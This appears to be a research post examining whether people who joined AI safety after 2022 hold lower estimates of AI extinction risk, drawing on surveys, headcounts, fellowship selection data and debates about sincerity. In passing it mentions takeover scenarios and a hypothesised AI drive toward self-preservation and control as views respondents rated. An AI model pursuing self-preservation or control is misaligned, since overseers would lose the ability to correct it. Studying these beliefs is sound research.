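Two polls of nearly the same community, taken nine months apart and well before any newcomers arrived, differed by 17 points. A later poll with different invitees and wording, such as the 2026 summit survey, would have to differ from these by more than that for the difference to be good evidence about newcomers.

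### Whether estimates were already moving

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would put more than 10% on a permanent and drastic loss of value caused by unsolved technical safety problems. In 2021, only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those employers (58%) gave more than 10% on the research question. Among the technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 did. Bensinger attributed the lower share at least partly to shifts in the field since 2017, but he also thought it cast doubt on his original claim. Nobody had surveyed these researchers in 2017, so the 2021 result can only be compared with his guess.

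Other insiders guessed too low. Before the results came out, a reader who kept a database of published risk estimates predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% on the research question, both less than half the actual figures. The reader later found that the survey's results ranked about fourth highest among some 15 earlier estimates, most of them from people at the same organisations. Bensinger suspected that optimists were more willing to publish a number. He argued that someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. If he was right, the early field would seem less worried from its public statements than it was, and a later anonymous survey could appear to show a rise that never happened.

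Clarke and colleagues came closer to measuring how individuals' estimates changed over time. They asked about a scenario named after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered the probability they gave this scenario. This large shift, two years before ChatGPT, occurred among existing members and was not caused by newcomers.

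Their p(doom) may not have fallen, because, as Clarke and colleagues point out, respondents may just have come to think that some other disaster would happen first. The survey asked people to assume an AI catastrophe and divide the probability among scenarios. The medians were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios described, and 20% for "other scenarios". The five were the *Superintelligence* scenario, two in which AI systems with the wrong goals gradually or suddenly take away humanity's influence, war, and deliberate misuse. Someone could move half of their probability from a hostile superintelligence to an AI-assisted war without changing the total. The 69% also relies on respondents' memories of their earlier views, and it leaves out anyone who had quit by 2020.

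Respondents generally had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). They also disagreed sharply about the scenarios, and each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. A reader who summarized Clarke and colleagues' results saw this as another reason not to take Bensinger's numbers too seriously.

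### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the last large forecasting exercise on extinction risk before ChatGPT. Its 169 participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the results for all causes combined. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters.

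According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance, almost twice the 2.13% they gave one caused by AI. However, they considered AI roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction.

The tournament experts' median for extinction caused by AI, 3%, is well below the 10% median in Clarke and colleagues' survey, but differences between the questions explain much of the gap. Clarke and colleagues' question covered more than extinction, and their median halved to 5% when they set a limit of 50 years. The remaining difference, between 5% and 3%, is too small to show that the tournament had recruited a less worried group. It is also unclear how many of the tournament's AI experts worked on safety. One person familiar with the project first said that many of them seemed to have thought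 about existential risk little more than an ordinary AI researcher would, but later became less sure.

More of the experts than the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup (42% against 9%), which may explain part of the gap between their estimates. The 42% covers all the experts, including specialists in other risks such as nuclear war and pandemics, so the share among the AI experts could be higher or lower. The median estimates of extinction risk from AI, 3% for the AI experts and about 0.4% for the superforecasters, are 2.6 points apart, while the shares of meetup-goers are 33 points apart. As a rough calculation that treats the medians as means, attendance alone would account for the whole gap if meetup-goers in both groups put the risk about 8 points higher than everyone else. A difference of 8 points is believable, given what people at effective altruist organisations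 told Clarke and Bensinger. But worry about AI could as easily lead people to attend meetups as result from attending them, and many people go only once, for reasons unrelated to AI.

Anchoring may also have affected the forecasts. A forum commenter noted that participants saw earlier estimates of existential risk from AI, mostly around 5%, and suggested that the experts stayed near that figure while the superforecasters were more willing to move away from it.

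The tournament is an awkward baseline for later surveys because its participants had not yet seen ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. Language models did much better than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The superforecasters had also said that their forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 would more than quadruple if they knew that human-level or economically transformative AI would exist by 2070. By their own reasoning, the news of the next few years should have raised their estimates. That effect alone could hide a fall caused by newcomers to the field when the tournament is compared with a later survey.

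## Who joined after 2022 and why

The AI safety field grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in September 2025, according to estimates by Stephen McAleese, who has tracked its size in posts on the field's forums. Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one full-time equivalent.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Increase | Newcomers' share if nobody left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
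| Technical | 300 | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Non-technical (policy, governance, advocacy) | 100 | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| **Total** | 400 | 1,100 | 700 | 64% |

If all 400 of the earlier workers had stayed, the other 700 would be newcomers, or 64% of the total. Departures raise that share. If a quarter of the earlier workers had left by 2025, there would be 800 newcomers, or 73%. The separate newcomer shares for technical and non-technical work are less certain, because people move between the two. In McAleese's data, MIRI switches from technical research to advocacy in 2024, and anyone who made that switch was new to advocacy but already worked in the field.

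If newcomers made up 64% of the field, a mean p(doom) 10 points below the incumbents' would lower the overall mean by 6.4 points.

### How far to trust the headcount

McAleese found organisations through Google and an AI research tool, then looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He calls the final figure for each organisation an intuitive guess.

The count leaves out many academics. One who works on technical safety objected that much safety research happens at institutions that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. McAleese agreed and said he would not have counted someone who splits their time between new alignment methods and ordinary research on language models.

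He probably also undercounted company staff. His list has 40 technical safety workers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one reader thought DeepMind alone had more than 40. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone working on safety at the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which could mean up to a few hundred people. However, she seems to define safety more broadly, including harm to users' mental health.

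Some of his other figures are too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on governing the most powerful future systems. His list of organisations also includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which mainly study AI's present effects on society. Many of their staff would probably say they work in AI ethics. Counting them as part of the field can make it look less worried about extinction even if nobody has changed jobs.

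The 2022 figure may be too low, which would exaggerate the growth. McAleese counted only 100 non-technical workers in 2022, but his 2025 list has 294 at organisations that already existed then. Those organisations may have grown, but he also added some that he had missed the first time. If every organisation that existed by 2022 was already as large as it is in the 2025 list, the field had about 700 people in 2022, and newcomers made up at least 37% of it in 2025. The real share is probably well above this cautious minimum, since some of the larger employers, such as Anthropic, had only just started by 2022. Newcomers are likely to be a majority, but their share could be below 64%.

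Conference papers better show the growth among academics. In 2026 a team used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. The model labelled 48 papers from 2022 as AI safety, and 744 from 2025. The team also searched the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them for five of the nine papers from 2019 but only 150 of the 954 from 2026. The search missed some links, but most of the recent papers clearly came from outside the dedicated safety organisations.

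Many of these researchers may not consider themselves part of the field. The largest topic was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which interests many people who never think about extinction. If these researchers do count as members, newcomers outnumber earlier members by far more than in McAleese's figures.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable headcount for 2026. A review of the field's hiring needs that spring included one in a list of what its writer most wanted to see. It projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships during the year. If a quarter of them found permanent work in the field, that would be 500 to 625 people, about half of McAleese's 2025 total. The number could be much lower, because some people attend several fellowships and the jobs may not exist.

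### What training programmes know about entrants

Training programmes publish much more about entrants' skills and later jobs than about why they came, and almost nothing about their p(doom). Their data do show that people can be interested in AI safety long before they first work in it. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, followed up the people who took its alignment course in 2022. When the course began, 18 of them were working more or less full time on AI safety, and 123 (37%) later were. BlueDot estimated from their survey answers and earlier career plans that only 20 of the additional 105 would not have been in the field without the course.

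Anyone in this group who started a safety job after November 2022 counts as a newcomer, although they chose to study alignment before ChatGPT existed. The old entry filter could therefore already have affected who was in the group. If most of the 105 started work after November 2022, they would account for up to 15% of the 700 additional workers in McAleese's estimates.

Some of the best evidence on how that filter now works comes from MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Its application form for summer 2026 asked people to rank the risks from AI, and each applicant received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their ranking matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) compared the scores of about 2,200 applicants with the mentors' decisions. Among the highest-scoring fifth of applicants,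 15.1% made at least one mentor's list of preferred candidates, compared with 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth.

These figures imply an average score of about 69 for all applicants and 77 for those on a mentor's list, so selection raised the average by about eight points. The write-up concludes that most of this increase came from screening before mentors saw the applications, but its own numbers make that doubtful. In the whole pool, a randomly chosen applicant on a mentor's list had a 65% chance of outscoring one who wasn't, where 50% would mean no relationship. Among applicants for empirical research who reached the final stage, the chance was still 61%.

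An applicant can rank AI takeover as the worst risk and still think it only 1% likely, so the score doesn't measure p(doom). High scorers may also have read more, or been better at guessing what the selectors wanted to hear. The analysis is unsigned and appears to have been written partly by an AI system, so its exact figures warrant some caution.

Technical skill seems to have mattered more. In an overview of the same project, MATS (2026) reports that scores on a coding test predicted admission in three cohorts, with chances of 70–78% on the same measure. The scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later assessments of the fellows' performance.

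One of the people who run MATS described a similar shift in a forum discussion. They said mentors increasingly wanted people who could do research, usually machine-learning experiments, and cared less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. They thought the average fellow spent much more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier, and they approved of the change. But they rejected a claim that half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk, and noted that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025.

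A critic from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, was not reassured, because tougher competition gives applicants more reason to tell selectors what they want to hear, and the people who most want a highly paid machine-learning job have a strong incentive to apply. The critic worried about recruiting people who didn't seem to care deeply about existential risk. Neither side had data on what fellows believed. Their exchange supports the claim that MATS now selects more for technical skill, but technically skilled applicants can also have a high p(doom).

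Alumni surveys provide little evidence about motives. When MATS asked former fellows in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill and 30 named a stronger résumé. Those are benefits they noticed afterwards, and a stronger résumé would also help someone who joined to prevent extinction. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni. *MATS alumni impact analysis* mentions three early fellows who said they were working on AI capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. Two of them were helping to train Anthropic's models, one of whom described the job as both alignment and training. Their job titles don't show how dangerous they think AI is.

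### Mid-career entrants and evaluation teams

Experienced professionals who want to join the field say that extinction worries them. In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 people who were trying to move into AI safety from areas such as government, law, technology and healthcare, and to seven people who led organisations or helped match candidates with jobs. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience, called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Their motives included concern about catastrophic risk, a wish to use their experience on something important, and a sense of responsibility that parenthood had strengthened. At least three had given up stable, well-paid jobs.

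This is weak evidence about newcomers in general, because most of the interviewees came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, and many had not yet found a job in the field. The interviewers didn't report how many people gave each motive. Some candidates may also have been out of work, since several interviewees said that cuts in government, charities and large technology companies had left experienced people looking for mission-driven work.

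Candidates also adapt their stories. One interviewee had tried describing the same experience differently depending on whether an organisation seemed to care more about competence or commitment to the mission. Other candidates presumably do the same, so the reasons people give in job applications are poor evidence of what they believed beforehand.

The interviews are more useful as evidence of how employers choose. Five people involved in hiring described questions that were meant to be about values but tested familiarity with the community, such as which events applicants had attended and whether they knew its vocabulary. Applicants could pass or fail these questions regardless of how much they worried about AI. Employers who hire this way mostly admit people who have spent time around the field's arguments. If those arguments raise people's estimates of extinction risk, hiring still partly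 selects for higher estimates, as the old filter did.

The spring 2026 hiring review found that organisations could usually recruit finance and legal staff from outside the AI safety community, but wanted programme managers who already knew it. For senior operations posts, they often had to choose between young applicants who shared the mission and experienced ones who didn't. The review relied heavily on anecdotes, but it does identify one group of newcomers who could have joined without much prior interest in extinction risk. Surveys of researchers would leave most of them out.

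Someone who runs a job-listing site for AI safety makes a stronger claim about changing motives. They argue that teams which test models for dangerous behaviour no longer want applicants with vague existential worries, but engineers who can build tests, such as one for what an AI agent does with access to a computer's command line. The post gives no count of job advertisements and promotes the writer's own site. It also shows no calculation for its claim that anyone who searches only for "AI Safety Engineer" will miss 90% of the jobs.

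McAleese's data show that evaluation has been a major source of new jobs. METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which all test advanced models, opened in 2023 and had about 100 technical workers between them by 2025. That equals a third of the net increase in technical workers. But the skills listed in a job advertisement don't show why people applied, and an engineer may have learned to build good tests because they were frightened of AI.

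### The dispute over sincerity

Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, has said he finds it hard to trust that AI safety people really care about AI safety. One of his examples was Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which he had thought existed to reduce existential risk until he learned that it didn't. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, supported faster AI development, partly so that his family and friends could benefit sooner. Dickens admired Sevilla's openness, but guessed that for every organisation as transparent as Epoch, at least three others were pretending to care about existential risk.

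Dickens's reasons were mostly about incentives. Many people in the field have worked for AI companies or stand to make money from them. Researchers who enjoy machine learning often conclude that more machine-learning research is the best way to make AI safe, and they would have to stop if governments paused AI development. These are good reasons to be suspicious, but Dickens didn't name the three or more pretenders or say how he arrived at that ratio.

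Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, said he would be "completely shocked" if half of the safety staff he knew at DeepMind and other AI companies were not highly motivated by reducing existential risk. He said many had entered the field because arguments about the risk had convinced them, and some willingly gave up credit for their work if they thought it was helping. He added that people who just wanted enjoyable machine-learning work had plenty of other places to go.

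Nanda and Dickens could both be right. Dickens was guessing about organisations across the field, while Nanda was describing colleagues he knew personally, who may be more like him than the average employee is. Nanda's claim would hold even if a third of those colleagues had little interest in existential risk. He also didn't say when they joined, so his impression can't show whether newcomers are less sincere than veterans.

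Dickens and Nanda also had different standards for caring. Dickens later explained that he would count someone as "not really caring" if they were sincerely worried but persuaded themselves that whatever suited them was also good for safety. Nanda was asking whether concern about the risk drove what people did, even alongside other motives, so someone with mixed motives could meet his standard but not Dickens's.

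In the same exchange, Dickens was disturbed that people in the field called news of AI progress "exciting". Nanda replied that anyone who felt the full emotional weight of each advance would soon burn out, so most of the people who remain don't feel it. Nobody has measured whether people who burn out have higher estimates of extinction risk than those who stay, as the people who left did in the worked example.

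### Careers and high estimates

Sevilla's views show that a person's motives and risk estimates can be only loosely connected. He put the chance that AI would be bad for humans overall at 15%. He worried more about a small group gaining too much power, and about people gradually losing influence to AI, than about a violent takeover. He still wanted faster development, because he was unwilling to sacrifice the interests of people alive today for a small reduction in long-term risk.

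Self-interest can be compatible with a fairly high p(doom). Dickens reports meeting people who would accept some risk of extinction in exchange for a chance that AI lets them live forever, and he thinks this trade makes sense for a selfish person whose p(doom) is below about 25%.

Better pay also attracts people with high estimates. A programmer with two children and a p(doom) of 40% might have turned down a poorly paid safety job in 2019 and accepted a well-paid one in 2025. Three of the mid-career interviewees said they could afford to change careers but knew people who couldn't. Higher salaries would bring some of those people into the field, along with others who mainly want the money. Even in the worked example, six of the 40 career entrants put the risk at 30% or more.

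### Is broader recruitment a good idea?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the field has been recruiting the wrong people. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that most researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

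Wentworth explains this partly by selection. In his example, two new researchers start work, one on a very hard problem and the other on an easier one. After a few months, the first correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. The second has some results, so he carries on and keeps getting funded. Over time, the people who remain in technical research are mostly those who chose easier problems. He adds that many newcomers flinch when they first meet a problem with no obvious starting point, and then find a reason to work on something else.

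He mainly blames effective altruism's student clubs, which he says supply fairly typical science and engineering students who lack the skill to make progress on the hardest problems. He would rather recruit people with the technical ability of a physicist with a doctorate. His essay is poor evidence that newcomers arrived with less conviction, because the student clubs were part of the old route into the field, and recruiting physicists for their technical ability could bring in people with less prior conviction.

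Critics rejected much of Wentworth's account. One reviewer said he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows, and that much of what he disliked was a sensible choice to work on problems where progress was possible. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference Wentworth had praised, called blanket dismissals of mainstream alignment research silly. A more favourable reviewer found the essay insightful but thought researchers could do great alignment work by following their curiosity. None of them had systematic data on newcomers' ability, so the dispute depends largely on which research each person values.

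Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) makes the opposite case, that the movement is too narrow. It describes a March 2026 protest in San Francisco that drew at most a couple of hundred people, most of them white men, with signs about the danger of superintelligent AI. It argues that politicians respond to organised voters, and that far more people would join a campaign that also covered jobs, children's safety and data centres. In a 2025 poll it cites, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

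Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that such a coalition would eventually drop existential risk. He thinks expert credibility is one of the movement's greatest strengths and that a badly run popular campaign could damage it. His objection depends on the new supporters caring less about extinction than existing members do, which the poll makes plausible.

However, most of those supporters would never join the AI safety field. A parent who marches against a data centre belongs to a political movement, and their p(doom) would not be included in an average of people who work on AI risk full time. Such supporters would affect the average only if campaign groups hired many of them. Someone from well outside the field can also join because of extinction risk. John Sherman worked in television and video production in Baltimore and says he knew nothing about AI until a couple of years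 ago. He then read an article by Yudkowsky in Time, which predicted that everyone on Earth would die if someone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions. Sherman now runs a non-profit that warns the public about the danger, and extinction is still his main concern.

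## What machine-learning academics believe about extinction risk

The academics who have moved into AI safety since 2022 came from a discipline far larger than the field they joined. To survey AI researchers in 2024, a team at University College London had to build its own list of them (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team collected 43,325 papers posted to a preprint server under four AI headings between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors. This count is generous because it includes scientists from other disciplines who apply AI and social scientists who study it. A narrower count, limited to six leading machine-learning venues, is about 20,000 contactable authors a year.

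By McAleese's estimates, the AI safety field gained about 300 technical workers between 2022 and 2025. Even if all of them had come from the UCL list, they would account for fewer than one in 500 people on it. A survey of machine-learning academics therefore mostly covers people who did not move into AI safety.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of such surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. In 2016 and 2022 the group surveyed researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The third survey, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates to October 2023, kept nearly the same questions but added four more venues. The number of respondents rose from 738 in 2022 to 2,778.

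Only one question in the 2016 survey touched on extinction. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day outdo humans at every task, and their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, as it was in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 survey added a general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and a version of it about losing control of AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% for the general question and 10% for the version about control in both 2022 and 2023.

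AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median of 10% for the general question, double the 2023 figure. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports the same median.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
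|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Even chance of machines that outdo humans at every task by | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Median risk, general question | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The doubling overstates the change, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If half the respondents saw the general question, as in 2023, and their answers were about as spread out as they were then, that rise is a little under two standard errors, so chance could have produced it. When AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to all three versions of the question, 51% were 10% or higher. If two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, the pooled median would have been below 10%.

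Estimates probably did rise somewhat, though. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace and Sandkühler report that between 38% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, depending on the question. Only the loss-of-control question had a median of 10%, so the 51% must come from that question. A year later, the share across all three versions of the question combined reached 51%.

The response rate also fell, from 15% to 10%, which could explain the whole rise in the mean. Suppose no researcher changed their mind between the surveys, but a third of those who would have replied in 2023 ignored the email in 2024. If that third had averaged 12%, the rest would average 18.3%. A fairly mild difference between those who kept replying and those who stopped would therefore produce the same rise as researchers becoming more worried. However, nobody has shown that less worried researchers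 stopped replying, and the two surveys went to authors from different years.

Surprisingly, respondents' median estimate of the risk of an extremely bad outcome did not change between 2016 and 2023, even though the date by which they saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at everything moved 14 years earlier. After ChatGPT, machine-learning academics as a whole seem to have changed their views about when advanced AI would arrive much more than their views about whether it would be a disaster.

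The December 2024 answers were 21 months old when they were published. The only newer survey is an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the outlet Cybernews. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 9.7% of them expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative. The poll asked a different question from the earlier survey and included too few people to show a trend.

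### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey. He declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

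Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In the FAQ she adds that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried. If that had been true, the public would have had a good reason to relax, but even rough guesses show that it was false.

Dietterich is right that these answers aren't risk analyses, and Grace doesn't claim that they are reliable forecasts. But the built-in assumption Dietterich objects to can't explain the headline figures, because the 2023 question that contained it got lower answers on average than the general extinction question, which didn't contain it. Van Erven's complaint has a similar problem, since answers were higher when the question named loss of control as the mechanism.

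*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that most machine-learning researchers hold a belief that a probability of AI catastrophe would represent well. It argues that they are used to setting aside hypotheses that lack evidence, and that a survey forces them to give a number. Grace points out that someone who privately thought the chance was one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair reply to the claim that respondents who type 5% mean a tiny probability, but it doesn't show that they would type 5% again a month later. If many academics have no settled estimate, those who move into safety may pick one up from their new colleagues, and the answer they would have given a survey beforehand matters less.

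### Who replied

If other skeptics see the questions and refuse to answer, as Dietterich did, the people who remain will be more worried than the profession as a whole. At the 2024 response rate, a modest bias would have a large effect. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51% of pooled answers at or above 10% would correspond to only 34% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted.

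Grace doubts that the bias is nearly this large. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid participants, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The biases that AI Impacts could measure also pointed in different directions. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher estimates of the risk.

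Her best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the survey defined as a particular interest, so at most roughly that share came from the AI safety community. Others answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had at most come up in conversation a few times. They had little reason to take the survey to raise an alarm, yet their median probability for extinction or severe disempowerment was still 5%.

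Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of AI gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the other respondents. In the 2020 and 2021 surveys of the safety field, the medians ranged from 10% to 30%. If thinking about advanced AI were enough to produce estimates near the upper end of that range, the academics who had thought about it most should have given much higher estimates than the rest. They did not, which moderately supports the idea that the early field's high estimates came partly from who joined it. The support is only moderate because social impacts include much more than extinction, and an academic with a particular interest in them might study bias or unemployment.

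### The 3% figure

Nature reported in April 2026 that only 3% of AI researchers consider existential risk their greatest worry, a figure from the UCL team's survey that seems to contradict all this.

O'Donovan and colleagues emailed a survey to 99,516 people chosen at random from their list of authors. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and they analysed 4,260 completed responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 respondents answered in their own words. The researchers sorted each answer by hand into up to three categories.

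Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the full list. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk got 3.4%, but several related categories could include people with the same fear: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety worries (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these would total 12%, more than malicious use, if no answer were counted twice. The true total is probably lower, because some answers had several labels and not everyone who wrote "AGI" was thinking of extinction. The 3.4% does not look like a good measure of how many respondents worry about losing control of AI, or even of how many worry about it most.

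UCL asked each researcher for the one thing that worried them most, and that wording matters more than how the answers were sorted. Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) treated the finding as a measure of whether researchers worry at all. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of a flood of convincing fake videos at 100% could reasonably name the videos. In December 2024, 83% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Half of the same sample still gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

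O'Donovan and colleagues criticise Grace's survey for asking for probabilities, which they think treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how varied their concerns are. Grace responds that only about 4% of the people UCL contacted ended up in its analysis, compared with the 15% who answered her survey in 2023. UCL's low rate is a reason to distrust its exact percentages, but it can't explain why the two surveys' results differ. They would differ even if both surveys were done perfectly, because UCL's measures people's largest worry and Grace's measures their p(doom).

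Even 3.4% would be a large pool for recruitment. If that share held across the 165,226 authors on UCL's list, it would be about 5,600 people, or five times McAleese's estimate of the size of the entire AI safety field in 2025.

### What academics know about the arguments

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 people, of whom about two-thirds were academics and at most ten worked on safety. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, along with about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. He also sent it to fellows of the Cambridge AI safety programme where he was working, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

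To decide what to ask, Field drew on interviews by Vael Gates, who in early 2022 had presented 97 AI researchers with the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts, then turned them into nine statements for his respondents to agree or disagree with.

The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The first group also wanted human-level AI built sooner than the second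 did.

Most academics were not firmly in either camp. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 3.27 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 1.57 among safety researchers. For the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, academics averaged 3.95 and safety researchers 4.71. Apparently, an academic can think that the risks are overstated and also that someone should be working on them. Roughly that attitude would lead a person to join the field with a low p(doom).

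Field also asked respondents how well they knew AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the predicted tendency of advanced AI systems to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it.

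People who knew the concept were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Even this may come largely from the safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than everyone else. If they rated their familiarity about two points higher than the others did on the five-point scale, they alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.18, even if familiarity and worry were unrelated among the academics and company staff. This weakens Field's suggestion that much skepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the literature.

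His experiment with reading material gives the literacy explanation little support. Each respondent read one of four texts, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the danger of misaligned AI and, for comparison, a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming texts had effects similar to the magazine article's. With 87 people spread over four texts, the experiment could only have detected a large effect. A few minutes of reading is also very different from the way people come to change careers.

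Gates also drew a practical conclusion from the interviews: machine-learning researchers prefer technical, less philosophical material written by and for other machine-learning researchers. If academics now come to AI safety through such material, their route differs from that of the student who read *Superintelligence* and found the forums. A researcher could read several good interpretability papers, start writing their own, and eventually take a safety job without ever working through the argument for extinction. That would weaken the entry filter, though someone who finds the technical papers worth reading may already suspect that the problem is serious.

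### Why the newcomers may not resemble their old colleagues

None of these surveys recorded whether respondents later moved into AI safety, so they don't provide separate estimates for academics who did. Those who switch are probably more worried than their colleagues because of the entry filter. Consistent with this, the safety researchers in Field's survey were much more worried than the academics. But he surveyed both groups after they had chosen their work, so part of the difference may have developed after they started it.

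The AI Impacts figures can at least show how much depends on who switches. In December 2024, 49% of the pooled answers were below 10%, 25% were from 10% up to 25%, and 26% were 25% or more. The mean was 18.2%, which would fit averages of 2%, 13% and 54% in those bands, though these averages are guesses.

- If academics in every band are equally likely to move into safety, the newcomers will average about 18%.
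- If those in the middle band are twice as likely to move as those in the lowest, and those in the top band four times as likely, the newcomers will average about 31%.

For comparison, the mean in Clarke and colleagues' survey of the field was 23%, and in Bensinger's about 40%. If academics joined the field regardless of their views on risk, they would probably lower its average. If the more worried ones were more likely to join, even to a degree that doesn't seem extreme, they might leave the average unchanged or even raise it, depending on which survey better describes the earlier members. The low median among machine-learning academics doesn't show which way newcomers would shift the average, because the field could grow a lot by recruiting only a small share of them. If the respondents were typical, about 5,000 of the nearly 20,000 researchers invited in 2024 would put the risk at 25%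 or more, which is several times the number of technical safety workers in the world.

The 18% figure would be a rough minimum if the academics who switched were at least as worried as those who stayed, but they could be less worried. An academic might switch because interpretability is a good topic with growing conferences, or because a company pays better, and someone who sees AI as a controllable tool may find it easier to believe that safety research will succeed. Finding out would require a survey of academics who switched. The 2026 summit survey does not provide this, because hardly any academics took part.

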